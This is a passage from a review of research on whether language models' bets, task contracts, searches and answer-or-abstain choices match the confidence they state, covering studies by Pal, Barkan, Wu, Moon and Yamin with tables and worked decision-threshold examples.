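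Traders who already have something at stake are an exception. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) extends the Kelly formula to cover existing bets. Suppose a trader with $100 puts the probability at 50% when the price is 45.4 cents. The formula gives a stake of about $8 on "yes". If the trader already stands to win $50 if the event occurs, the formula gives a stake of about $15 on "no", as insurance. The models in the experiment by Pal and colleagues had $100 and no earlier bets to insure.

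### Four models in 2022

Researchers compared language models' bets with their beliefs before the models could reliably state a probability. In *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, Tang and Kejriwal (2022) tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BigBird, which score a list of possible answers rather than writing their own. In a typical question, the user wins a car if a coin lands heads and loses a pen if it lands tails. The model chooses whether to bet on heads, tails or neither.

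Tang and Kejriwal also asked each model which of the two items was worth more, and scored its bets by that answer. If a model answered that a pen was worth more than an aeroplane, betting to win the pen counted as correct. Guessing would score 33%. Before any training on bets or values, the models scored 25% to 53% by their own answers and 25% to 50% by the items' real values, so errors about value did not explain the poor bets.

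After being trained to compare values, the models picked the more valuable item every time, but their scores on bets still ranged from 25% to 52%. Training on bets brought them close to 100% on questions of the same form, but performance fell by about a quarter when the questions used a die or a pack of cards instead of a coin. The questions never stated how much money the model was wagering, so Tang and Kejriwal assumed an amount when they worked out the right answers.

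The beliefs in that study were about what things are worth, and the chances were always even. Current models can estimate the probability of a real event and take bets on it without special training. Most of the models that Pal and colleagues tested could bet correctly on a fair coin. It is still an open question whether models' bets match the probabilities they state when asked separately.

### Bets on forecasting questions

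Pal and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Every question had at least 100 forecasters and opened after 1 January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. The crowd's forecast served as the market price.

The researchers measured each model's belief in two ways. They asked it to state a probability between 0 and 1, and they asked for a one-letter answer, T or F, and calculated the probability the model assigned to T. They then showed the model the price and told it to bet part of its $100 to maximise either its average wealth or the average logarithm of its wealth.

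No model bet on the side implied by its belief more than 79% of the time, under either measure or either aim. Some models, including the GPT models, bet on the wrong side more than half the time. When the aim was to maximise the logarithm of wealth, most models also sized their bets so poorly that betting nothing would have been closer to the best bet.

Sampling noise could account for some of the wrong-side bets, as it can for mismatches near a screening threshold. Yamin, Tang and colleagues measured an average standard deviation of about 0.10 in models' estimates on medical cases. With that much noise, the stated probability and a fresh estimate fall on opposite sides of the price 27% of the time if the price is 0.10 from the model's average estimate, and 4% of the time if it is 0.20 away. A consistent but noisy model's bets would therefore match its stated probabilities 79% of the time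 if the price were always about 0.12 from its average estimate.

Noise of this kind can't produce mismatches more than half the time, though, because two independent draws from the same distribution agree at least half the time. Something must have shifted the GPT models' estimates or bets in a particular direction.

Seeing the price may have shifted the models' estimates, but a shift part of the way towards it should not change which side they buy. The models gave their first probability before seeing the crowd's forecast, and the betting prompt told them to form an estimate after seeing it, so a sensible forecaster might well move towards the crowd. A model that moves from 30% part of the way to a price of 45.4% is still below the price and should still buy "no". The move only makes the result more sensitive to noise.

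Other features of the prompt could affect which side a model bets on. The published version of the betting prompt contains one worked example, in which a trader whose estimate is ten points above the price buys "yes". A model that copied the trader's choice would buy "yes" even after stating a probability below the price. The prompt also required a bet, so a model that agreed with the crowd still had to pick a side. In the first version of their paper, Pal and colleagues add that they told the models the market was fair, which a model could take to mean that the price was right and neither side was better.

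The models' bets went in much the same direction under both aims, with a correlation of about 85% to 90%. This suggests that the bets followed something stable, perhaps the estimate each model formed after seeing the price. If so, the models' estimates changed between the two prompts, but their bets matched their estimates at the time. Researchers could test this by recording the later estimate and comparing it with the bet.

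The mismatch is a problem for developers because the probability a model reports doesn't predict its trades. One remedy is to have the model make the forecasts and ordinary software make the trades. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) found that explicit rules for choosing trades, setting their size and limiting risk improved results without changing the forecaster, although its sample was modest.

### Looking up an answer or defending it

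Pal and colleagues later revised the paper, renamed it *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* and added a test of tool use. They gave models 400 trivia questions and measured how confident the models were in their answers. They then asked the questions again, offering a search tool that would return reliably correct answers, and told the models to use it only if unsure. A consistent model should search more often when it is less confident.

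This test has no correct search rate. Searching carries no penalty, so a model optimizing only for accuracy would search every time, and "unsure" could mean 50% or 95% confidence. Pal and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten equal groups by confidence and check whether the search rate falls steadily as confidence rises. Their score is a rank correlation, which is +1 if the rate always falls and −1 if it always rises. They report that models were inconsistent to some degree in this test, as in the other two.

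In the similar user-challenge test, a model answers a question and the user replies with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". The model should stand by its answer more often when it was more confident initially. The test used 479 short programs whose output the model had to predict, 1,000 factual questions (SimpleQA), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,000 school mathematics problems (GSM-Symbolic). The table gives the rank correlations when confidence is measured as the probability a model puts on the word "true" when asked whether its answer is right.

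| Model | Program output | SimpleQA | GPQA | GSM-Symbolic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | −0.89 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 0.35 | 0.81 | −0.47 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
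| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best here despite doing badly in the betting test, so a model can evidently be consistent in one kind of decision and not in another.

With only ten groups, a rank correlation between about −0.65 and +0.65 could easily arise by chance, so the negative scores on GPQA don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro or Mistral Small gave way more readily when confident. Llama's −0.89 on SimpleQA is too far from zero for that explanation. However, the researchers also measured confidence by sampling 100 answers and counting how many agreed with the model's original one, and by that measure Llama's score on the same questions was +0.64. The −0.89 may therefore result from how the researchers measured Llama's confidence rather than from how it responded to users.

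A model can also get a high score when its confidence hardly affects what it does. For example, a model that defends 90% of its least confident answers and 91% of its most confident ones could score +1.

Small changes to the prompt improved the scores of the three open models. When Pal and colleagues asked them to end each answer with a percentage for their confidence, their average score rose by 0.19 when confidence was measured by sampling, but by only 0.01 when it was measured by the probability of "true".

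### Contracts for work the model may fail

A model that takes on tasks also bets on its own ability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Declining earned nothing, so a risk-neutral model should accept whenever it puts its chance of success above 50%.

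Barkan and colleagues selected 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each contract in a series of nine was either solvable or not, which gives 512 possible sequences. Every model faced all of them, one contract at a time, and could see its earlier contracts, results and total profit. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and included GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 and several versions of Claude Sonnet. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances.

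For each contract, the model gave a probability of success and then a decision in the same reply. A rational agent's threshold for accepting a contract may depend on how much money it has, so Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far, from −$8 to +$8. In each group, they found the threshold that correctly classified the most decisions. In an invented example, if a model with no profit accepted at 60%, 80% and 90% but declined at 40%, 50% and 70%, a threshold of 75% would classify five of the six decisions correctly. The average accuracy across profit levels was close to 100% for every model.

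This method somewhat inflates scores. A model that accepts 95% of contracts will score at least 95%, because a threshold below all its estimates matches every acceptance. The groups at the extremes are also tiny. Only two of the 512 sequences begin with eight solvable tasks, so a model could reach a profit of $8 before its last contract about twice, and a threshold can almost always fit two decisions. These groups count as much in the average as those with hundreds of contracts.

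The thresholds also give a utility function, which describes how much a model values each level of profit. At the threshold p_T, accepting and declining are equally good, so the possible gain and loss must balance:

p_T × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p_T) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)],

where w is the profit so far and u(w) its value to the model. The scale is arbitrary, so Barkan and colleagues set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1. If the threshold at zero profit is 60%, the equation becomes 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × [0 − u(−1)], so u(−1) is −1.5 and losing the first dollar hurts 1.5 times as much as gaining one helps. If the threshold at a profit of $1 is also 60%, the second dollar is worth only 0.67. Repeating the step gives the whole curve.

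The equation guarantees that every model's curve rises with profit for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 100%, since each extra dollar is worth a positive multiple of the one before. Barkan and colleagues count this rise as a sign of rationality, but the evidence that the models decide rationally depends on how well a threshold fits their decisions.

Every model's curve showed risk aversion at every level of profit, meaning the thresholds were above 50%. For most models, risk aversion was roughly constant at profits of −$2 and above, and weaker below that. However, the instructions warned that some contracts were very challenging and told the model to decline any it wasn't confident of completing. A model with a threshold of 70% may simply have been following those instructions.

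A high threshold can also correct for overconfidence. All the models overestimated their chances, and their average predictions were still above 50% after they had failed about half the time. If a model succeeds at only half the tasks it rates at 80%, it maximises its average profit by accepting only tasks it rates above 80%. Barkan and colleagues calculate utility from the stated probabilities, so their method would count this sensible correction as risk aversion.

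The profits fit that interpretation for some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, as a perfect judge of its own ability would. Its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it was no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, but its profits rose. The average profit per contract, in dollars, is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks accepted and the share of unsolvable tasks accepted. A model that accepts 95% of solvable tasks and 90% of unsolvable ones makes 2.5 cents, and one that accepts 70% and 30% makes 20 cents (these figures are also invented). The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even.

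Barkan and colleagues found that decisions closely followed stated probabilities, while Pal and colleagues found that bets often contradicted them. The experiments' designs explain much of this difference. In the contract experiment, the model decided just after writing down its estimate, so it had no time to form a different one.

### Calibration, capability and consistency

Pal and colleagues report that better-calibrated models were in some cases less consistent. This is possible, since a model can have either property without the other, but the betting test is weak evidence for it. The test covered only seven models, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers also measured calibration on 127 other questions, because the outcomes of the 366 betting questions were not yet known.

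Comparing three ways of measuring confidence supports the weaker claim that good calibration doesn't guarantee consistency. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better, while a higher consistency score is better.

| Measure of confidence | Calibration error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 0.428 | 0.472 |
| Stated probability | 0.127 | 0.361 |
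| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.117 | 0.614 |

Stated probabilities were almost as well calibrated as agreement among samples, but they were much less consistent with the models' actions. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not use every measure on the same models and tests.

These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that consistency rises with capability, because calibration differs from capability. When Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on single programming tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. In their revised paper, Pal and colleagues also found a moderate positive correlation between consistency and performance on the task itself.

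The studies have no models in common, and Smolin and Wilder's strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, is much newer than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smolin and Wilder's bets are also easier to get right, because they have fixed odds and many cases are far from the threshold. In a prediction market, the threshold is the crowd's forecast, and a good forecaster will often be close to it. A model that improves its forecasts may therefore bet on the wrong side more often, because a smaller error is enough to change the side.

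Smolin and Wilder's main measure of predictability also allows each question its own threshold, so a model that accepts a 9-to-1 bet only when its stated probability is above 30% can score well if it does so reliably. The direction test would count all of that model's refusals between 10% and 30% as mistakes.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues object that Pal and colleagues have no formal account of when beliefs and actions should correspond. The objection seems too harsh for the betting test, where the price determines which side a model should take given its stated probability. It fits the user-challenge test better, because how readily a model should give way to a user also depends on how often the user is right. In their own clinical tests, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, Yamin, Tang and colleagues found only small discrepancies between beliefs and decisions for the strongest models.

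Acting in line with beliefs may be harder in longer tasks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action AI agents preferred as they reasoned, along with six of their beliefs about the current situation. The agents switched from the best action to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six beliefs remained correct. A planning mistake could explain these 66 switches, since an agent that understands its current situation can still misjudge what its next action will lead to.

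## Answering or abstaining under a stated penalty

If a model loses points for wrong answers and may abstain, choosing to answer is a bet that its answer is right, much like its earlier decisions to accept contracts for programming tasks. Its confidence is the probability it gives to being right.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns nothing. At confidence p, answering is worth p − k × (1 − p) points on average. The model should therefore answer when

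p ≥ k/(1 + k).

This is the usual decision threshold, 1/(1 + r). A wrong answer is the false positive and loses k points. Abstaining when the answer would have been right is the false negative and gives up 1 point, so r is 1/k. A penalty of 3 points gives a threshold of 75%, and a threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t).

Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answer to a question. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the expected score for answering is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 points, so the model should answer. With a penalty of 3 points, the expected score is 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.60 points, so the model should abstain even though its answer is probably right.

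Another scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so the threshold is t. With t at 0.75, the model in the example has an expected score of 0.60 if it answers and gets 0.75 if it abstains.

Converting between a penalty and a confidence threshold is easy to get wrong. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, which proposed putting such rules in prompts, paired a penalty of 2 with a threshold of 75%. A penalty of 2 implies a threshold of 66.7%, so a model with 70% confidence should answer under the stated penalty but abstain under the stated threshold.

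### Refusals at low and high risk

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave models multiple-choice questions, told them how many points each outcome was worth and instructed them to score as high as possible. They submitted the study to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They call their September 2025 revision a preprint, and no conference or journal version seems to have followed.

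Every question had four options, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right, and a model should answer every question whenever the threshold is below 25%. The table shows how often three models declined to answer graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The last column is for a game that requires no knowledge, in which one of four identical boxes contains a prize and the model may decline to open any.

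| Points if right / wrong | Threshold | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Refusals in the box game, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | never answer | 7% | 42% | 6% | 93–99% |
| 1 / −8 | 88.9% | 6% | 22% | 5% | 97–100% |
| 1 / −4 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% | 98–100% |
| 4 / −1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 2–8% |
| 8 / −1 | 11.1% | 3% | 6% | 3% | 0–5% |
| 1 / 0 | always answer | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

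All three models refused more often as the risk rose, but still answered far too often. GPT-4o answered 93% of the questions in the first row, where no answer can earn a point. With a penalty of 8, it answered 94%. If it had been at least 88.9% sure of each of those answers and well calibrated, it would have got at least 84% of the whole set right. Its scores imply that it got about half right, so either it was badly overconfident or it did not apply the penalty.

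The models' written reasoning points to the second explanation. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* reports a manual check of 100 responses. The models calculated an expected value in only four, all correctly. In the other 96 they judged intuitively, and some of those judgements were too cautious. In one response, the model put its confidence at 95% but refused because a loss of 8 outweighed a gain of 1, although answering had an expected value of 0.95 − 0.40 = +0.55 points.

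In the box game, 95 of 100 responses calculated an expected value. The refusal rates alone would not have shown this, because a model could get every row right by opening a box only when the gain exceeded the loss. A prize of 2 against a loss of 1 would have been a better test, because the gain exceeds the loss but opening a box loses 0.25 points on average.

### Splitting the task into steps

Wu and colleagues suspected that the models could weigh payoffs but failed to do so while also working out an answer. They therefore split the task into answering the question, estimating confidence in the answer and deciding whether to submit it. One version put all three steps in a single prompt, while the other used a separate prompt for each step and passed the results on to the next.

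The next table gives average scores for six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and MedQA uses questions from medical licensing exams. A model scores 1 if it answers every question correctly and 0 if it refuses every question.

| Prompt | MMLU, 1 / −8 | MedQA, 1 / −8 | GPQA, 1 / −8 | MMLU, 8 / −1 | MedQA, 8 / −1 | GPQA, 8 / −1 |
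|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not stated, no option to refuse | −0.41 | −0.62 | −3.66 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Three steps, one prompt | −0.39 | −0.60 | −3.43 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Three steps, separate prompts | 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

Neither stating the payoffs nor listing the steps in one prompt made much difference. Giving each step its own prompt helped a great deal when the penalty for errors was high. However, all six models still scored below zero on GPQA, which is worse than they would have done by abstaining on every question.

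When the penalty for errors was low, separate prompts lowered the average score by leading models to refuse questions they should have answered. A general increase in caution would raise scores at high risk and lower them at low risk, and this seems to explain much of the change in GPT-4o mini. Its low-risk score on GPQA fell from 0.32 without stated payoffs to 0.14.

GPT-4o did respond to the payoffs. With separate prompts, its GPQA score barely fell at low risk and rose from −3.21 to −0.05 with a penalty of 8. With a penalty of 4, it rose only from −1.41 to −1.12. The most likely reason is that most of GPT-4o's confidence estimates fell between the two thresholds, 80% for a penalty of 4 and 88.9% for a penalty of 8, although it was right about half the time. It had begun to apply the thresholds, but its estimates were too high for it to abstain often enough with a penalty of 4.

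Part of the benefit came from better confidence estimates. Models were better calibrated when the second prompt showed only the letter of the chosen answer than when it included their reasoning, which seems to make them more confident in that answer. The final score was also higher with only the letter in 10 of 12 comparisons on MMLU.

Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern. With a penalty of 8 on GPQA, separate prompts raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. Their results for three steps in one prompt are less trustworthy, because with a penalty of 4 both scored about −2.7, almost exactly what random guessing would earn. An error in reading their answers may have caused this.

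### Abstaining more often without applying the threshold

When a prompt states a penalty and mentions abstaining, a model may abstain more often only because of the mention. Moon designed an experiment to separate the two effects, using four families of small open models: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The experiment included three versions from each family, taken from successive stages of training, for a total of 12 models.

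The models answered short factual questions under a rule with a stated threshold, using the scoring that awards t points for abstaining. Half of the prompts included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon varied the threshold and the line independently on the same 500 questions. The table shows how often the released version of each model abstained.

| Model | Rule only, 50% | Rule only, 75% | Rule only, 90% | With the line, 50% | With the line, 75% | With the line, 90% |
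|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 | 5% | 6% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 | 12% | 10% | 8% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Mean of all 12 versions | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Abstention had little room to rise with the line, but that doesn't explain why it failed to rise without it.

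Moon also checked whether decisions on individual questions were consistent across five thresholds. A model with 60% confidence should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 75%. Abstaining at 50% but answering at 75% is inconsistent with any fixed confidence, which would have to be both below 50% and above 75%. Under the rule alone, an average of 13.5% of questions had at least one such reversal, compared with 40.1% for the released OLMo 3.

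The evidence of reversals is strongest for OLMo 3. Another language model decided which replies counted as abstentions, and many of the replies it counted did not explicitly state an abstention. When Moon counted only abstentions declared in the first sentence, reversals stayed between 32% and 54% for the three OLMo 3 versions but fell to 2.3% or less for the other models. A stated threshold might also change a model's confidence, which would make some reversals consistent.

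The wording mattered more than the threshold's value here too. Four prompts all implied a threshold of 75%. The model abstained 20% of the time with the original rule, 24% with a penalty of 3 points, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. It abstained 55% of the time when a line in the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know" without giving a threshold.

Larger models do better, but still not well. Moon cites Kalai and colleagues' tests of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. These models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% each scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Models can also abstain too often. Moon reports that Kumaran and colleagues found GPT-4o abstaining on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, though it hardly ever abstained in the multiple-choice tests.

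### Decisions when the probability is supplied

A model might ignore a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its confidence. To avoid this problem, Moon gave each model a question, the model's earlier answer, and a stated probability that the answer was correct. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. The probabilities were 20%, 40%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95%.

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should switch the model from answering to abstaining at the four probabilities from 60% to 85%. The model should still abstain at 20% and 40%, and still answer at 95%. Moon's measure is the average fall in the chance of answering at the four probabilities where the decision should change, minus the average fall at the other three. The subtraction removes any general tendency to answer less when the prompt mentions a higher number.

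A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The average score across the 12 versions was 0.037, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but far too small to be useful. To illustrate with invented figures, a model would get this score if its chance of answering fell by 10 percentage points in the first group and 6.3 in the second (0.100 − 0.063 = 0.037).

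A low score doesn't prove that a model's thresholds are wrong, because inconsistent choices also lower it. A model with the right thresholds would score 0.22 if its log-odds of answering rose only one for one with the log-odds of the stated probability. Moon therefore also fitted thresholds to the models' choices. The released OLMo 3's fitted thresholds were 55%, 64% and 68% when the instructed ones were 50%, 75% and 90%, so they rose about a third as much as they should have. Tulu 3's thresholds moved in the wrong direction, and OLMo 2 barely responded even to the stated probability.

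The effect was larger, with the average score rising to 0.182, when Moon removed the question and answer and told the model only that it was answering a quiz question and had a candidate answer. Moon did not test why, but the differences between the families suggest some possible reasons.

| Family (mean of three versions) | With the question and answer | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
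| OLMo 2 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM3 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

One plausible cause is that a model shown a real answer forms its own opinion of it. Tulu 3 gave its own confidence about as much weight as the stated probability, and its score rose most when there was no answer to judge. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability and its score still doubled. The question may also distract a model from the payoffs, as Wu and colleagues suspected. The abstract scores are also less certain, because they come from one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold rather than 50 questions. Showing the question without an answer, or with another model's answer, would help separate the causes.

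A model that applies a probability it is given won't necessarily apply its own. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 when given a probability along with the question and answer. When they answered questions themselves, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

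Ordinary software can apply the threshold in place of the model, as it can in trading. Moon measured confidence by the probability of "true", as Pal and colleagues did, and used questions with known answers to convert that number into a realistic estimate of the chance that the model's answer was right. Software then released the answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold.

The software released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. When the models decided for themselves under the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. With a penalty of 1, the software earned about 0.18 points per question, and the models' own decisions earned 0.05. With a penalty of 3, the difference was too small to be sure of.

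These gains depend on using suitable questions to calibrate the scores. When Moon calibrated them on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the software did worse at a threshold of 75% than it would have by abstaining every time. The software will always release fewer answers as the threshold rises, but it can't make a poor confidence estimate accurate.

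The Behavioral Alignment Score, a metric introduced in April 2026, evaluates confidence with this use in mind. It scores a stated confidence by the answer-or-abstain decisions that it would support across different levels of risk. A simple version of the calculation gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1. A confidence of s supports answering at every threshold below s, where a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is

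- s, if the answer is right;
- s + ln(1 − s), if the answer is wrong.

At a stated confidence of 60%, a right answer scores +0.60 and a wrong one −0.32. At 90%, the scores are +0.90 and −1.40, and at 99% a wrong answer scores −3.62. The loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, because the penalties at the highest thresholds are very large.

A model gets the highest average score by stating its actual chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time averages +0.23 if it states 60% and −0.02 if it states 90%. If p is the chance of being right and s is the stated confidence, the expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p. Ordinary calibration error also penalises overconfidence, but it counts a ten-point gap the same whether the stated confidence is 60% or 99%, whereas this score penalises false near-certainty much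 more.

The calculation uses only the model's stated confidence and whether its answer was right, so it doesn't require testing whether the model would answer or abstain when told the penalty. A model that honestly states 60% confidence but still answers under a penalty of 3 gets the same score as one that states 60% and abstains.

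## Changed beliefs, misapplied costs and training against both

A model that states 60% confidence and then answers under a penalty of 3 points may have misapplied the penalty. Or the mention of a penalty may have raised its confidence above the 75% threshold for answering before it decided. These faults need different remedies, and the final decision alone doesn't show which one occurred.

For example, a model might be asked whether to offer support to a student who may drop out of university. Offering support costs 20 if the student would have stayed anyway, and not offering it costs 80 if the student drops out, so the cost ratio is 4 and the decision threshold is 0.20. Before seeing any costs, the model puts the probability of dropping out at 0.30. At that probability, offering support has an expected cost of 0.70 × 20 = 14 and not offering it has an expected cost of 0.30 × 80 = 24, so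 the model should recommend support. The table shows five ways it might respond once the prompt includes the costs.

| Probability stated with the costs | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of holding | Decision | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14 | 24 | act | no error |
| 0.30 | 14 | 24 | hold | costs misapplied |
| 0.15 | 17 | 12 | hold | belief changed, costs applied correctly |
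| 0.15 | 17 | 12 | act | belief changed and costs misapplied |
| 0.60 | 8 | 48 | act | belief changed, decision unaffected |

A test that checked only the decision would pass the last two responses, although the model's belief changed in both. The change is a fault because the costs are not evidence about whether the student will drop out.

### Twenty subjects and eight framings

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues built a benchmark that measures the two faults separately. They took 20 public datasets on subjects such as credit-card default, machine failure, spam and heart disease, and turned ten rows from each into short written cases, 200 in all. They combined every case with five pairs of costs, whose ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5 and 10 give thresholds of 90.9%, 83.3%, 50%, 16.7% and 9.1%.

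Each combination appears in eight formally equivalent framings from four classes. The table gives the payoffs for a cost ratio of 5.

| Class | Framing | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Protective action | Intervention | Pay 100 to avert a loss of 600 |
| Protective action | Insurance | Pay a premium of 100 for cover against a loss of 600 |
| Hedge or offset | Betting | Stake 100 to win 500 |
| Hedge or offset | Trading | Pay 100 for a contract that makes a profit of 500 |
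| Sure or contingent payoff | Contingency | Take a flat fee of 100, or 600 only if the event occurs |
| Sure or contingent payoff | Holdout | Sell for 100 today, or wait for 600 only if the event occurs |
| Abstract ratio | Loss ratio | Missing the event is five times as costly as a false alarm |
| Abstract ratio | Utility ratio | Acting correctly earns five times as much as holding correctly |

No prompt states the threshold, so the model has to derive its decision from the payoffs. The researchers tested six small open models: Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 12B, and Qwen3.5 2B, 4B and 9B. Each model answered directly, reasoned step by step, or reasoned after reading worked examples. Each of these conditions had 16,000 decision prompts, counting two attempts at every combination.

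### Two error measures and an allowance for noise

The researchers compare the probability that the model gives with each decision to its earlier average, from the five answers it gave without seeing any costs. They use two measures:

- *Belief distortion error* is the average absolute difference between the probability given with the decision and the earlier average.
- *Belief-conditional decision error* is the share of decisions that differ from the one required by the costs and the probability in the same response.

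If the model lowers its probability from 0.30 to 0.15 and withholds support from the student, the first measure's total rises by 0.15, but the decision counts as correct under the second measure. If the model stays at 0.30 and withholds support, the first measure's total doesn't change, and the decision counts as an error under the second.

Sampling noise would produce some belief distortion error even if the costs had no effect. Write σ_C for the standard deviation of repeated probabilities given with a decision, and σ_A for that of repeated probabilities given without one. Averaging five answers divides the second variance by five, so the expected difference from noise alone is

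floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, converts the standard deviation of a normal distribution centred on zero into its average absolute value. The researchers remove this floor by subtracting squares:

excess = √(error² − floor²),

or zero if the error is below the floor. With a floor of 0.035, as when both standard deviations are 0.04, a measured error of 0.10 leaves an excess of 0.094, and one of 0.04 leaves 0.019. These figures are approximate, because models tend to state round numbers rather than values that follow a normal curve.

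### What untrained models get wrong

When the models answered directly, the larger ones contradicted their own probabilities almost as often as the smaller ones, with error rates between a quarter and a half.

A model that ignored the costs and decided by which outcome was more likely could make many of these errors. At a probability of 0.30, it would hold under all five pairs of costs. That is wrong for the two lowest thresholds, so its error rate would be 40%. At a probability of 0.05, it would make no errors. Error rates above 40% need further explanation.

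Some of the apparent errors may reflect attitudes to risk. Six of the eight framings include no instruction to maximise average payoff, so a loss-averse model could consistently decline a favourable bet. The two abstract framings include an instruction to choose the lower expected cost or the higher expected reward, so refusals there are harder to justify by loss aversion.

Reasoning step by step reduced the decision error to 5–8% for Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B. The three smaller models still erred in 15–50% of cases, even with worked examples. The improvement may not come from reasoning alone, because the step-by-step prompt also included an instruction, absent from the direct prompt, to calculate the expected value of each option and choose the better one.

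Reasoning helped less with keeping beliefs stable. The excess belief distortion was 0.16 to 0.24 when models answered directly, and 0.10 to 0.27 when they reasoned or had worked examples. A shift of 0.16 could move the model's estimate for the student from 0.30 to 0.14, below the 20% threshold.

A changed belief may be justified in this benchmark, because the betting prompt mentions a bookmaker and the trading prompt a trading desk, whose prices could count as evidence. The published averages combine all eight framings, so they don't show how much of the shift could be justified this way. This justification doesn't apply to the intervention framing, because the price of helping a student is not evidence of whether the student will leave.

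### Training on a model's own probabilities

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on example prompts and the desired responses. In each example, the desired probability was the model's own earlier average, and the desired action was the one that this probability and the stated costs required. If a model's average for the student had been 0.30, all its examples about that student would use 0.30, and the desired action would be to offer support at a cost ratio of 5 and to hold at a ratio of 1.

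The examples never showed whether the student dropped out. If they had, a model might have made better decisions simply because its forecasts improved, and the researchers could not have told whether it had learned to apply the costs.

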